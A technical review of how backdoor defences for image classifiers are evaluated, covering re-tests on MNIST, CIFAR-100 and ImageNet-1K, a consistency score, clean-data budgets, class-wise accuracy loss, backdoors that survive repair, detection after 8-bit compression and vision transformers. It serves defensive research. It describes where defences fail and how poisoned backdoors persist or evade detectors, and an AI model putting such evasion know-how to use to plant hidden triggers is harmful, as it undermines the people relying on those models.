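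Trap and Replace lost most of its accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which may have happened because its new head has to learn all 1,000 classes from a small clean set. Wang and colleagues had tested it on CIFAR-10, the 43 traffic signs of GTSRB, and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. That subset contains full-sized photographs, so the number of classes is a likelier cause of the drop in accuracy than image size.

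BaDExpert kept clean accuracy high but left most of the attack in place. Its 76.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K is higher than the average for undefended networks. A filter cannot improve the classifier, so either the average leaves out some of the weaker networks or it counts only the images that the filter accepted. Abad and colleagues leave gaps where a defence failed, so small differences between such averages mean little.

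The poisoning rate mattered much more for filters than for repairs. As the rate increased from 0.5% to 20% on CIFAR-100, the ASR rose from 41% to 95% with the filter Spectral Signatures and from 67% to 99% with BaDExpert, another filter. Among the repairs, it hardly moved with I-BAU (24.6% to 26.2%) and fell from 32% to 25% with NAD. The ASR may have risen with the filters partly because the attack usually gets stronger with more poison and these filters did little to stop it.

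### Results by architecture and trigger

Averages over four networks also hide large differences. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. Clean accuracy on DenseNet-121 was about 63%. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that the method particularly suits convolutional networks. The original experiments support this interpretation, since Wang and colleagues used two convolutional networks and no transformer.

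On MNIST, many other defences that preserved accuracy on the three convolutional networks lowered it considerably on ViT-B/16, and on CIFAR-100 many defences had their worst results on the transformer. The attacks were not much stronger on ViT-B/16 before any defence was applied. The average ASR of the five attacks on undefended CIFAR-100 networks was 77% for ViT-B/16, 76% for ResNet-18, 75% for DenseNet-121 and 66% for VGG-19. The poor results are therefore more likely due to how a transformer processes images than to stronger attacks.

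On ImageNet-1K the order reverses, and ViT-B/16 with Metasift gave the most usable model of all. ViT-B/16 started with an advantage, because without a defence it classifies 82% of clean images correctly, compared with between 58% and 70% for the other three.

The choice of trigger made little difference on MNIST but a large one on CIFAR-100. There, PDB and NAD reduced the ASR of some simpler triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to remove. Metasift and AIBD, a repair that draws on adversarial-example research, lowered its ASR only by ruining the classifier. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise against Narcissus, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

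A defence can also fail against an attack that researchers consider easy. Incompatibility Clustering, which filters training data, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. This result is a good reason to test defences against simple attacks, even though researchers sometimes assume that a defence that handles difficult attacks will handle simple ones too.

Abad and colleagues tested the three detection methods on ten poisoned models. The detectors generally found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. The description of this test mentions only poisoned models, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every model would have scored ten out of ten.

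### A score for consistency across datasets

To measure how much a defence depends on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). They take one experimental setting, such as BadNets on ResNet-18 at a rate of 1%, and record the ASR after the defence on each dataset. They then calculate how far these values lie from their mean, and average the result over all settings. With $E$ settings and $D$ datasets,

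$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,D}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|$$

where $\text{ASR}_{e,i}$ is the ASR in setting $e$ on dataset $i$, and $\mu_e$ is the mean over the datasets in that setting. A low score means that the ASR is similar everywhere.

If a defence leaves ASRs of 5%, 10% and 60% on the three datasets, the mean is 25%, the distances from it are 20, 15 and 35 points, and the MADS is 70 / 3, or 23.3. If another defence leaves an ASR of 90% on all three, the distances are all zero and the MADS is 0. The second defence is useless but gets a perfect score for consistency, while the first gets a worse score despite nearly removing the backdoor on two of the three datasets.

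The same problem appears in the real results. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB have the scores closest to zero, but on ImageNet-1K the first two lose most or nearly all of their clean accuracy and PDB has no result, as Abad and colleagues point out.

MADS is also affected by differences unrelated to the defence. On undefended ResNet-18 networks, Blended has an average ASR of 100% on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet-1K. A defence that changed nothing would get a MADS of 18.3 from those three values, only because the attack works better on some datasets. Calculating the score from the drop in ASR would remove this effect, but clean accuracy would still need to be reported beside it.

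### Equal amounts of clean data

Abad and colleagues ran each defence under its own assumptions, so their results compare defenders with different resources. The amount of clean data is probably the most important of these. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which introduced the SAU repair, reports results for different numbers of clean CIFAR-10 images. Against BadNets, clean accuracy was 90% with 2,500 images, 83% with 500, 68% with 50 and 51% with 10. The ASR stayed near 2% or lower with 50 or more images and rose to 14% with 10, so the ASR alone would hardly show that the repair had too little data.

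The original papers gave the defences more data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse used 10% of the training set and NAD used 5%. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 2%, clean accuracy fell by up to 10% for every method except the one the paper proposes, which does not change the trained weights.

An equal budget can still be unfair, because a small one favours methods that have little to fit. A fairer comparison tests defences at several budgets, as *BaDExpert* does for input filters. STRIP needs 100 clean images by default and Scale-Up needs none, but the paper tests both, along with its own filter, at 200, 400 and 2,000 images.

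Defenders' data budgets should also be stated as images per class. One percent of the training set is 500 images for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but that is 50 per class on CIFAR-10 and only 5 on CIFAR-100. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (2024) makes this argument and uses 2, 10 and 100 images per class. It adds that even 1% of a large dataset may be more than a real defender can get.

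In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) used the same three budgets in a much larger re-test. They ran 122,236 experiments on 16 repair methods, with eight attacks, three datasets and four networks. Repairs based on fine-tuning lost considerably more clean accuracy as the budget shrank, whereas most pruning methods changed little. No newer pruning method improved on the median results of Fine-Pruning. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU did better than plain fine-tuning at removing backdoors and restoring correct labels, and both lost some clean accuracy as a result.

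Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning both date from 2018, so this result is rather discouraging after six years of research. It is not fully independent of BackdoorBench, because Dunnett and colleagues used that project's code and many of its default settings.

### Default settings or tuned ones

A single setting can determine whether a repair works. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors gradually over 100 passes through the data at a rate of 0.001, and almost at once at 0.1. The best rate also differs between datasets. In a variant whose learning rate rises to a set maximum, the Blended attack still had an ASR of 98.8% on CIFAR-100 when the maximum was 0.1. On CIFAR-10, raising the maximum from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 91.9%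 to 88.1%.

A researcher who tunes a new defence but runs the others at their default settings can produce almost any ranking. Abad and colleagues recommend either using defaults for every method or tuning each with the same effort. They used defaults in their own experiments, which they consider the only fair and realistic option, but concede that this probably made several defences look worse than they are.

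The case for default settings is strong where tuning would rely on the ASR, because a defender cannot measure it. Dunnett and colleagues add that clean images set aside for choosing settings cannot be used for the repair, which matters most when few clean images are available.

A defender can, however, measure clean accuracy. Anyone who saw an ImageNet-1K classifier fall to 0.1% accuracy would try a gentler setting rather than deploy it. The ImageNet-1K results for NAD and I-BAU therefore show that the default settings fail on that dataset, but not that every setting would. The results are still useful to someone who plans to run the published code unchanged.

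Tuning a defence for clean accuracy alone can also leave the backdoor in place. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tested its own repair on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates. The default of 0.01 gave the best defence on average, while 0.1 damaged accuracy badly. A defender who considered only clean accuracy would have chosen 0.001, which gave the highest accuracy but failed against Blended and another strong attack.

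A better rule might be to fix an acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and use the strongest setting that stays within it, allowing every method the same number of attempts. Fine-Pruning already works roughly like this, since it deletes neurons until accuracy starts to fall. That may be one reason it still performs so well, although none of these studies tested this explanation.

A fair comparison also requires reasonable training settings for the model under attack. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studied models that several participants train together without pooling their data. It found that many earlier papers had used arbitrary training settings for the honest participants, which often made the backdoors stronger and the defences weaker. Well-chosen settings improved both accuracy and resistance to backdoors.

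The re-test by Abad and colleagues may have a similar problem. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of undefended VGG-19 drops from 72% without an attack to 54% under Blended and 52% under WaNet. A user would notice a loss of 18 or 20 points before running any defence.

### Repeated runs, a no-attack control and running time

Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times, with BadNets on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. Ranking defences by the table above is therefore risky. NAD and PDB differ by 1.5 points of ASR on CIFAR-100, and another run could easily reverse their order.

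Repeated runs should also vary whatever the defender cannot control. Dunnett and colleagues drew a different random set of clean images for each of their ten repeats, because with two images per class, the result may depend on which two the defender has.

In the re-test's no-attack control, where the CIFAR-100 training data contains no poison, undefended networks average about 80% accuracy. Eleven of the thirteen defences lower that by more than 8 points.

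| Defence applied with no attack present | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% |
| NAD | 68.3% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% |
| Metasift | 12.6% |
| AIBD | 3.6% |

Most users' models are presumably clean, so this loss would affect most users. The survey found that most papers do not discuss it. But the loss depends on the test. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* reports a control on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in which most defences barely harmed a clean PreAct-ResNet18. The exception was RNP, a pruning method, on Tiny ImageNet. The two studies differ in defences, networks and datasets, so their disagreement is a reason to repeat the control in each new setting rather than rely on an earlier result.

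Some defences are too slow to use on large datasets. PDB gave the best results on MNIST and some of the best on CIFAR-100, but PDB, AIBD and Incompatibility Clustering all failed to finish on ImageNet-1K within ten hours. Only about 5% of papers report running time, so a user would usually have to run a defence to discover that it is too slow. Some defences also take longer on a clean model than on a backdoored one, possibly because they keep searching for a backdoor that isn't there, so both times are worth reporting.

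Abad and colleagues ask researchers to measure these times on identical hardware and to report the time without a defence. Their MNIST runs used a different computer cluster from their other runs, so their times are easier to compare between defences on one dataset than between MNIST and the larger datasets.

### Varied attacks and adaptive attacks

Narcissus got past defences that removed BadNets, so a test needs different kinds of attack, not just more of the same kind. Abad and colleagues recommend attacks that hide in different places, such as the pixels, the network's internal features or its weights. Dunnett and colleagues found that the type of attack, the dataset and the amount of clean data available affected repairs most, while the poisoning rate made little difference to most repairs.

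Clean-label attacks can poison only images in the target class, which complicates comparison with dirty-label attacks at the same poisoning rate. At a rate of 20% on CIFAR-100, a dirty-label attacker alters 10,000 images, but a clean-label attacker can alter at most the 500 in the target class. On ImageNet-1K, a class is about 0.1% of the data, so Narcissus, a clean-label attack, cannot reach even the re-test's lowest rate of 0.5%. This may be why it hardly worked on that dataset.

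For this reason, Abad and colleagues ran Narcissus at fewer rates than the other attacks. An average over all rates therefore compares a clean-label attack that has few poisoned images with dirty-label attacks that have up to twenty times as many. It would be fairer to match attacks by their ASR before the defence, or at least to report that ASR beside each result.

How well a defence works can also depend on the form in which the model is deployed. Many companies compress a finished network by storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that this step made every defence in its benchmark ineffective, while the backdoors kept an ASR above 99%. If that result holds more widely, testing a defence only on the uncompressed model does not show whether it protects the compressed version that many people use.

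None of the five attacks in the 2025 re-test is designed to defeat a particular defence, so the experiments do not meet Abad and colleagues' own guideline that researchers should always include an adaptive attacker. This is understandable, because researchers have to design an adaptive attack separately for each defence, and a large grid of runs leaves no room for that work. But a fixed set of attacks would never have revealed the weakness in pruning that Liu and colleagues exposed with an adaptive attack.

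Passing an adaptive test is not enough either. Wang and colleagues tested Trap and Replace against attackers who knew about it, and report that it withstood them. But on ImageNet-1K, the classifier it produced got about 14% of clean images right.

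## Damage and surviving backdoors that the standard scores miss

A repair can keep clean accuracy high and bring the ASR close to zero but still leave a bad model. Clean accuracy is an average over classes, so it can stay high even if the repair has ruined accuracy on one of them. The ASR measures the repaired model's current response to the original trigger, so a low ASR doesn't rule out the backdoor coming back.

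### Accuracy lost in single classes

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure the damage class by class. If $A_c$ is the clean accuracy on class $c$, the class-wise preservation loss is

$$D_c=\max\left(0,\;A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}\right)$$

A class that improves has a loss of zero. The worst-class loss is the largest $D_c$. The tail loss is the average over the worst-hit fifth of the classes, which separates a repair that ruins one class from a repair that ruins many. With $C$ classes and $\alpha=0.8$, its formal definition is

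$$D_{\text{tail}}=\min_{\eta}\left[\eta+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\max(0,\,D_c-\eta)\right]$$

On CIFAR-100 this is the plain average of the 20 largest losses, and on CIFAR-10 it is the plain average of the two largest. GTSRB has 43 classes, and a fifth of that is 8.6, so the formula counts the eight largest losses in full and gives the ninth a weight of 0.6.

Overall accuracy can hide these losses because it averages over all classes. With 100 equally sized classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points. If another class gains 25 points at the same time, overall accuracy does not change.

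Both effects appear in a CIFAR-100 network with an Input-Aware backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image. Song and colleagues repaired it with D3, a method from *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) that moves the weights away from their backdoored values. Averaged over three runs, the ASR fell from 86.25% to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points in every run.

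The tail loss was 11.13 points, so the 20 worst-hit classes lost about 223 points in total. For the average over 100 classes to rise by 0.72 points, other classes must have gained at least 295 points in total. DER uses overall accuracy, so it would give this repair nearly the highest score possible for that network.

Song and colleagues tested six repairs against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, with 5% of the training set as clean data and three runs each. For each run they saved several versions of the repaired model, such as different pruning levels. From the versions with an ASR of at most 10%, they chose the one with the highest overall accuracy, then looked at individual classes. A real defender could not choose this way because they cannot measure the ASR, but this method gives every repair its best chance on the standard scores, which suits a study of what those scores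 miss. In the main experiment, fine-tuning and NAD never got the Input-Aware backdoor's ASR down to 10%, which leaves 48 combinations of repair, attack and dataset.

| Dataset, attack and repair | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Tail loss (points) | Worst-class loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WaNet, fine-tuning | 9.83% | +0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
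| CIFAR-100, BadNets, fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

The 52-point loss fell on the attacker's target class. Some of the neurons ANP deletes probably also help the network recognise real members of that class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations, the target class was not the worst hit in any run, so checking it alone would miss most of the damage.

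Different repairs also harm different classes. For each repair, Song and colleagues took the fifth of classes it harmed most. They then compared these sets between pairs of repairs, dividing the number of classes in both sets by the number in at least one. The median was 0.22. Two random sets of 20 classes out of 100 would score about 0.11, so the overlap is somewhat greater than chance, but there is no fixed group of fragile classes that a tester could monitor.

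Some of the smaller losses may be noise. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by one point. If a repair does no systematic harm but 25 images in each class switch between right and wrong at random, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 100 classes, the expected worst-class loss is then about 12.5 points and the expected tail loss about 7, which is close to what the table shows for fine-tuning against BadNets. Chance could explain much of the worst-class losses of between 9 and 17 points in seven of the 16 CIFAR-100 combinations, but not losses of 25 or 52 points.

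Song and colleagues did not run a no-attack control, but the gap they found between overall and class-wise results persisted with two other target classes, two other architectures and two clean-label attacks. The size of the gap can vary a lot. With D3 against BadNets on CIFAR-100, the tail loss was 18.22 points on ResNet-18 and 4.63 on VGG-19.

### Whether a low ASR lasts

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether repaired models stay repaired. Its measure, post-purification robustness, compares the ASR right after the repair with the ASR after a stress test. The stress test gives the model a slight opportunity to relearn the backdoor, but not enough for a network that never had the backdoor to learn it. If the ASR jumps, the repair probably left part of the backdoor behind.

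All the standard repairs tested did badly. The average recovery in ASR was about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, a fine-tuning method that moves the final classifier's weights away from their original values. Networks that never had a backdoor kept a low ASR under the same test, which is good evidence that the repaired networks had retained part of theirs.

Min and colleagues also ran an idealised repair, in which the defender knows the real trigger and trains the model on triggered images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the average ASR was 1.34% before the stress test and 2.22% after it. A lasting repair is therefore possible, although this one requires the real trigger, which defenders don't have.

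Min and colleagues attribute this to ordinary repairs stopping too early. These repairs move the weights just far enough to lower the ASR, leaving them close to those of the backdoored model, whereas the idealised repair moves them much further away. They built a new repair, Path-Aware Minimization, to move the weights further without knowing the trigger. With this repair, the average ASR rose from 2.24% before the test to 4.55% after it on the same CIFAR-10 network, and from 1.56% to 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

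These results may slightly overstate how well the method works. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used one strength setting against Blended and another invisible attack, and a higher one against BadNets and LC, but a defender wouldn't know which attack they faced. Min and colleagues suggest the more practical rule of choosing a setting that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed threshold.

Lasting repair may also conflict with class-wise accuracy. D3 also moves the weights away from the backdoored model, and it often caused large accuracy losses in single classes in tests by Song and colleagues. Min and colleagues report only overall accuracy, and Song and colleagues did not stress-test their repaired models, so none of these studies measured both durability and class-wise accuracy on the same repair.

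Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, look for the backdoor inside the network. They take the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, and compare their activity on triggered images across three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and one trained on clean data. The result is the backdoor existence coefficient,

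$$\text{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{S^{(l)}_{\text{backdoored}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers, and $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity between a model's activity in layer $l$ and the backdoored model's. The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. For example, if the similarity in a layer is 0.8 for the repaired model, 0.4 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model compared with itself, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

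The coefficient stayed well above zero for all the repairs, even where the ASR was close to zero. FST had an average ASR of only 2.40% on CIFAR-10 but a high coefficient, while I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU had lower coefficients. Only a researcher can compute the coefficient, because it requires triggered images and a clean model for comparison.

It may also overstate how much of the backdoor survives. A repaired model inherits its neurons from the backdoored model, but a clean model is trained separately, so its neurons in the same positions may not represent the same features. The repaired model could therefore resemble the backdoored one partly because it was derived from it.

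Zhu and colleagues also report that slightly altered triggers could set off the old behaviour in repaired models. When the researchers had full access to the model, the altered triggers succeeded 79.31% of the time on repaired models, averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, but also 61.72% of the time on control models that had never had a backdoor. Most of this success seems to come from neural networks' general sensitivity to small, carefully chosen image changes, so the difference of about 18 points is better evidence of a surviving backdoor than the 79% is.

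### The source of the clean data

Most repair experiments take the defender's clean images from the same dataset as the training images. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, varied the source of the clean images while keeping the amount fixed at 5% of the training set's size.

For CIFAR-10, the reserved images came from the original training set but were not used to train the network. A second set had altered brightness, and a third came from generative models. For the external set, Wei and colleagues shrank selected ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10's size. The table gives clean accuracy after repair for a PreAct-ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor.

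| Source of clean images | ANP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 89.03% | 88.72% | 90.20% | 86.79% |
| Altered brightness | 86.91% | 88.23% | 89.72% | 87.58% |
| Synthetic | 88.44% | 86.19% | 87.82% | 88.50% |
| External | 82.74% | 76.42% | 79.66% | 79.87% |

Fine-tuning left the model 12.3 points less accurate when it used external images instead of reserved ones. With ANP the difference was 6.3 points, perhaps because ANP only deletes neurons and has fewer ways to learn the peculiarities of the new images. The ASR was at most 3.23% in every cell of the table, so it does not show the difference in accuracy.

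The effect can be much larger on a harder dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images brought the ASR of BadNets down to 0.04% but left clean accuracy at 15.39%. A defender using generated images would need to check accuracy on real ones. By contrast, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports that D3 still performs well with a generated dataset.

Clean images from the network's own training set have a drawback too. Wei and colleagues selected them from the poisoned set, assuming perfect knowledge of which images the attacker had altered. These images preserved accuracy best, but fine-tuning on them struggled to remove the Blended backdoor. This fits BackdoorBench's explanation that fine-tuning hardly changes a network that already classifies the clean images correctly. Unfamiliar images force larger changes, which can weaken the backdoor but also reduce the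 network's accuracy.

Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration, which slightly changes each image before the repair so that the suspect model classifies it correctly with more confidence. This should make the images resemble the original training data. With external CIFAR-10 images, the method raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 15.39% to 39.62%, which is still poor.

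A backdoored model might guide the images towards its own trigger. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the changes and report that the adjusted images do not look poisoned, but the ASR rose slightly in some cases, for instance from 0.80% to 1.31% with FT-SAM and external images.

### Detectors on compressed models

A defender may also need to check a model after compression. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Rohan Pandey and Eric Ye claim that 8-bit compression defeats every detector they tested, but their experiment is very small. They applied five detectors to two ResNet-18 models, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, both with a BadNets backdoor, for a total of ten tests at each level of precision.

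The detectors found the backdoor in two of the ten tests at full precision and in none at 8 bits, which the paper reports as a fall in detection rate from 20% to 0%. Neural Cleanse made both detections. Activation clustering, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and a check based on Fine-Pruning had already failed at full precision, so compression cannot explain their failure. Pandey and Ye report no tests on clean models, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

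| Precision | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB ASR | Neural Cleanse on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Found | 96.0% | 99.4% | Found |
| 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Missed | 96.0% | 99.4% | Missed |
| 4-bit, simulated | 52.7% | 91.0% | Missed | 95.6% | 99.3% | Found |

Even Neural Cleanse's failure may have little to do with lower precision. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the patch it found for the target class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 over all classes, which revealed the backdoor. On 8-bit models, it found a patch size of exactly 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights distorts the loss so much that the search settles on the same poor solution each time.

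A software limitation seems more likely. Neural Cleanse needs gradients to adjust the patch, but Pandey and Ye used PyTorch, whose quantised operations support only the forward pass, according to its documentation. If the classifier returned no gradient, only the penalty on patch size would have guided the search, and that penalty is the same for every class. The 4-bit results fit this explanation. Pandey and Ye simulated 4-bit weights in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, where gradients work, and Neural Cleanse found the GTSRB backdoor despite the coarser rounding. It missed the one on CIFAR-10, but that model had lost 38 points of accuracy.

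The 8-bit models may also have been mostly full-precision. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation. In the PyTorch forum thread *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization*, babak_hss describes a small test in which this function converted the linear layer but not the convolution. The same limitation appears in another thread, *Dynamic quantize timm models*. ResNet-18 is almost all convolutions, with one linear layer at the end. If the function also left these convolutions unchanged, nearly all the weights kept their original precision, which would explain why accuracy and ASR changed by less than a tenth of a point.

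Older evidence shows that some detectors do fail on 8-bit models. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes backdoors that compression itself activates. It reports that two of the four detectors it tested, ABS and MNTD, missed the backdoor after compression, even when the trigger was a plain white square. MNTD relies on the model's raw output scores, and compression changes these from continuous values to integers between −128 and 127.

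Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before compression. This is sensible for an ordinary backdoor, but a backdoor that activates only after compression could pass that check. A defender therefore also has to examine the compressed model, using a detector that works on compressed models.

### The kinds of model tested

Song, Min, Zhu, Wei, Pandey and their co-authors ran their checks on image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. None of the five studies tested video classifiers, object detectors or point-cloud classifiers for class-wise loss, post-repair robustness, the effect of the clean data's source or detection after compression.

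Class-wise loss would be the easiest of these to measure elsewhere. Video and point-cloud classifiers give one label per input, so the formula applies unchanged. For an object detector, a tester could compare each class's average precision before and after the repair. The standard score for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), is an average over classes, so it also understates a large loss in one class. If a detector has 20 classes and a repair lowers the average precision of only one class, by 25 points, mAP falls by only 1.25 points.

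## Vision transformers: the same defences on a different architecture

Researchers used convolutional networks to design most of the defences described so far. A vision transformer performs the same task but processes the image differently, and some defences depend on the parts that differ.

### How the two architectures process an image

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a channel. Later layers apply filters to these channels, so their responses depend on larger areas of the image. Most of these networks also have batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using an average and a spread measured over many training images and stored with the model.

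A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/16, the transformer in most of these tests, normally takes 224 × 224 pixel images and cuts them into 16 × 16 pixel patches, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds one extra "class token" to collect information from the whole image. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small neural network processes each token separately. The model adds each step's output to the token's running total, called the residual stream. At the end, it classifies the image from the class token alone.

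For the attention step, the model multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these for all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

A token receives more of another token's value when its query matches that token's key more closely. The softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to 1. A patch in one corner can therefore affect any other patch within a single block, while a convolutional network needs several layers to carry information that far.

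Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which rescales each token using only that token's values. It stores no averages over the training images, so defences that inspect such averages cannot work on these models.

### Defences that need rewriting

The table sorts the recurring defences by what they need from the network.

| Defence | What it needs | What happens on a transformer |
|---|---|---|
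| ANP, EP, BNP | Batch-normalisation layers | Testers leave them out or rewrite them |
| Fine-Pruning | A last convolutional layer | The tester has to choose another layer to prune |
| NAD | Activity at each image location, summed over channels | The tester has to arrange the patch tokens as a grid |
| Fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU, SAU | Gradients | They run unchanged |
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients with respect to the image | It runs unchanged |
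| Activation clustering | Activity in the last hidden layer | It can use the final class token |
| STRIP | Predictions only | It runs unchanged |

A defence that runs unchanged may still work badly, because its default settings come from convolutional networks.

The need for batch normalisation is partly a matter of implementation. ANP's formula refers only to neurons and their weights, so it could be adapted for transformers. But batch normalisation can also affect a defence that doesn't inspect it. In their 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues left out the results of DBD, a training-time defence, on a VGG-19 without batch normalisation because they were unstable. DBD was stable on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and they could not explain the difference.

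Pruning faces a deeper problem because it assumes that a backdoor sits in particular neurons. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that features in a transformer's residual stream need not line up with single neurons. A feature can be a direction, a fixed mixture of many numbers in the token, so deleting one of those numbers would remove only a little of the feature. They add that methods for finding backdoors from the weights of convolutional channels do not carry over directly to transformers.

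One way round this is to prune only the inputs of the final linear classifier, which both architectures have, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. They first train the model to misclassify clean images and take the class it then favours as the likely target. Next, they train it to score that class well below the alternatives on clean images of other classes. Finally, they delete the classifier inputs whose weights for the suspected class changed most, and fine-tune briefly.

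With 100 clean images, the method lowered the attack success rate of BadNets on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 96.00% to 0.44%, and clean accuracy from 96.36% to 95.85%. Yang and colleagues report that it also works on vision transformers.

### BackdoorBench's results by architecture

BackdoorBench should offer the most direct comparison, because Wu and colleagues ran the same attacks on PreAct-ResNet18 and ViT-B/16, along with the defences that suit each. However, their overview of the defences uses PreAct-ResNet18, and their analysis of architectures covers only the three convolutional networks. The detailed ViT-B/16 results are in the supplement and on the online leaderboard.

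Karayalçin and colleagues cite the CIFAR-100 leaderboard as evidence that defences which work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on transformers, but they do not quantify the drop. Abad and colleagues also found that many defences performed worst on ViT-B/16 when tested on CIFAR-100, but not when tested on ImageNet-1K.

The paper gives clean accuracy for all four architectures after ordinary training without an attack. The figures for three of them are enough to show a problem with the comparison.

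| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65% | 92.4% | 96.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97% | 73.46% | 84.59% |
| GTSRB | 98.11% | 97.60% | 98.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.81% | 66.11% | 76.98% |

ViT-B/16 starts with accuracy 19 points higher than PreAct-ResNet18's on Tiny ImageNet, so it could lose 15 points to a defence and still be more accurate than a PreAct-ResNet18 that had lost none. Much of this lead almost certainly comes from pretraining on a larger dataset, since large transformers tend to overfit when trained from scratch on small ones.

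The attacks also differ in strength before any defence is applied. Karayalçin and colleagues examined the ViT-B/16 models that BackdoorBench offers for download and found that one attack, LF, never reached an ASR of 5%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, some others reached only 40% to 70%. A low ASR for LF after a repair is therefore not evidence that the repair worked, and including LF in an average makes a defence look better on transformers than it is.

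Wu and colleagues compared five attacks on the three convolutional networks with no defence applied. Blended had a similar ASR on all three. BadNets did especially well on VGG19-BN, while SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, whose triggers differ between images, generally did worst there.

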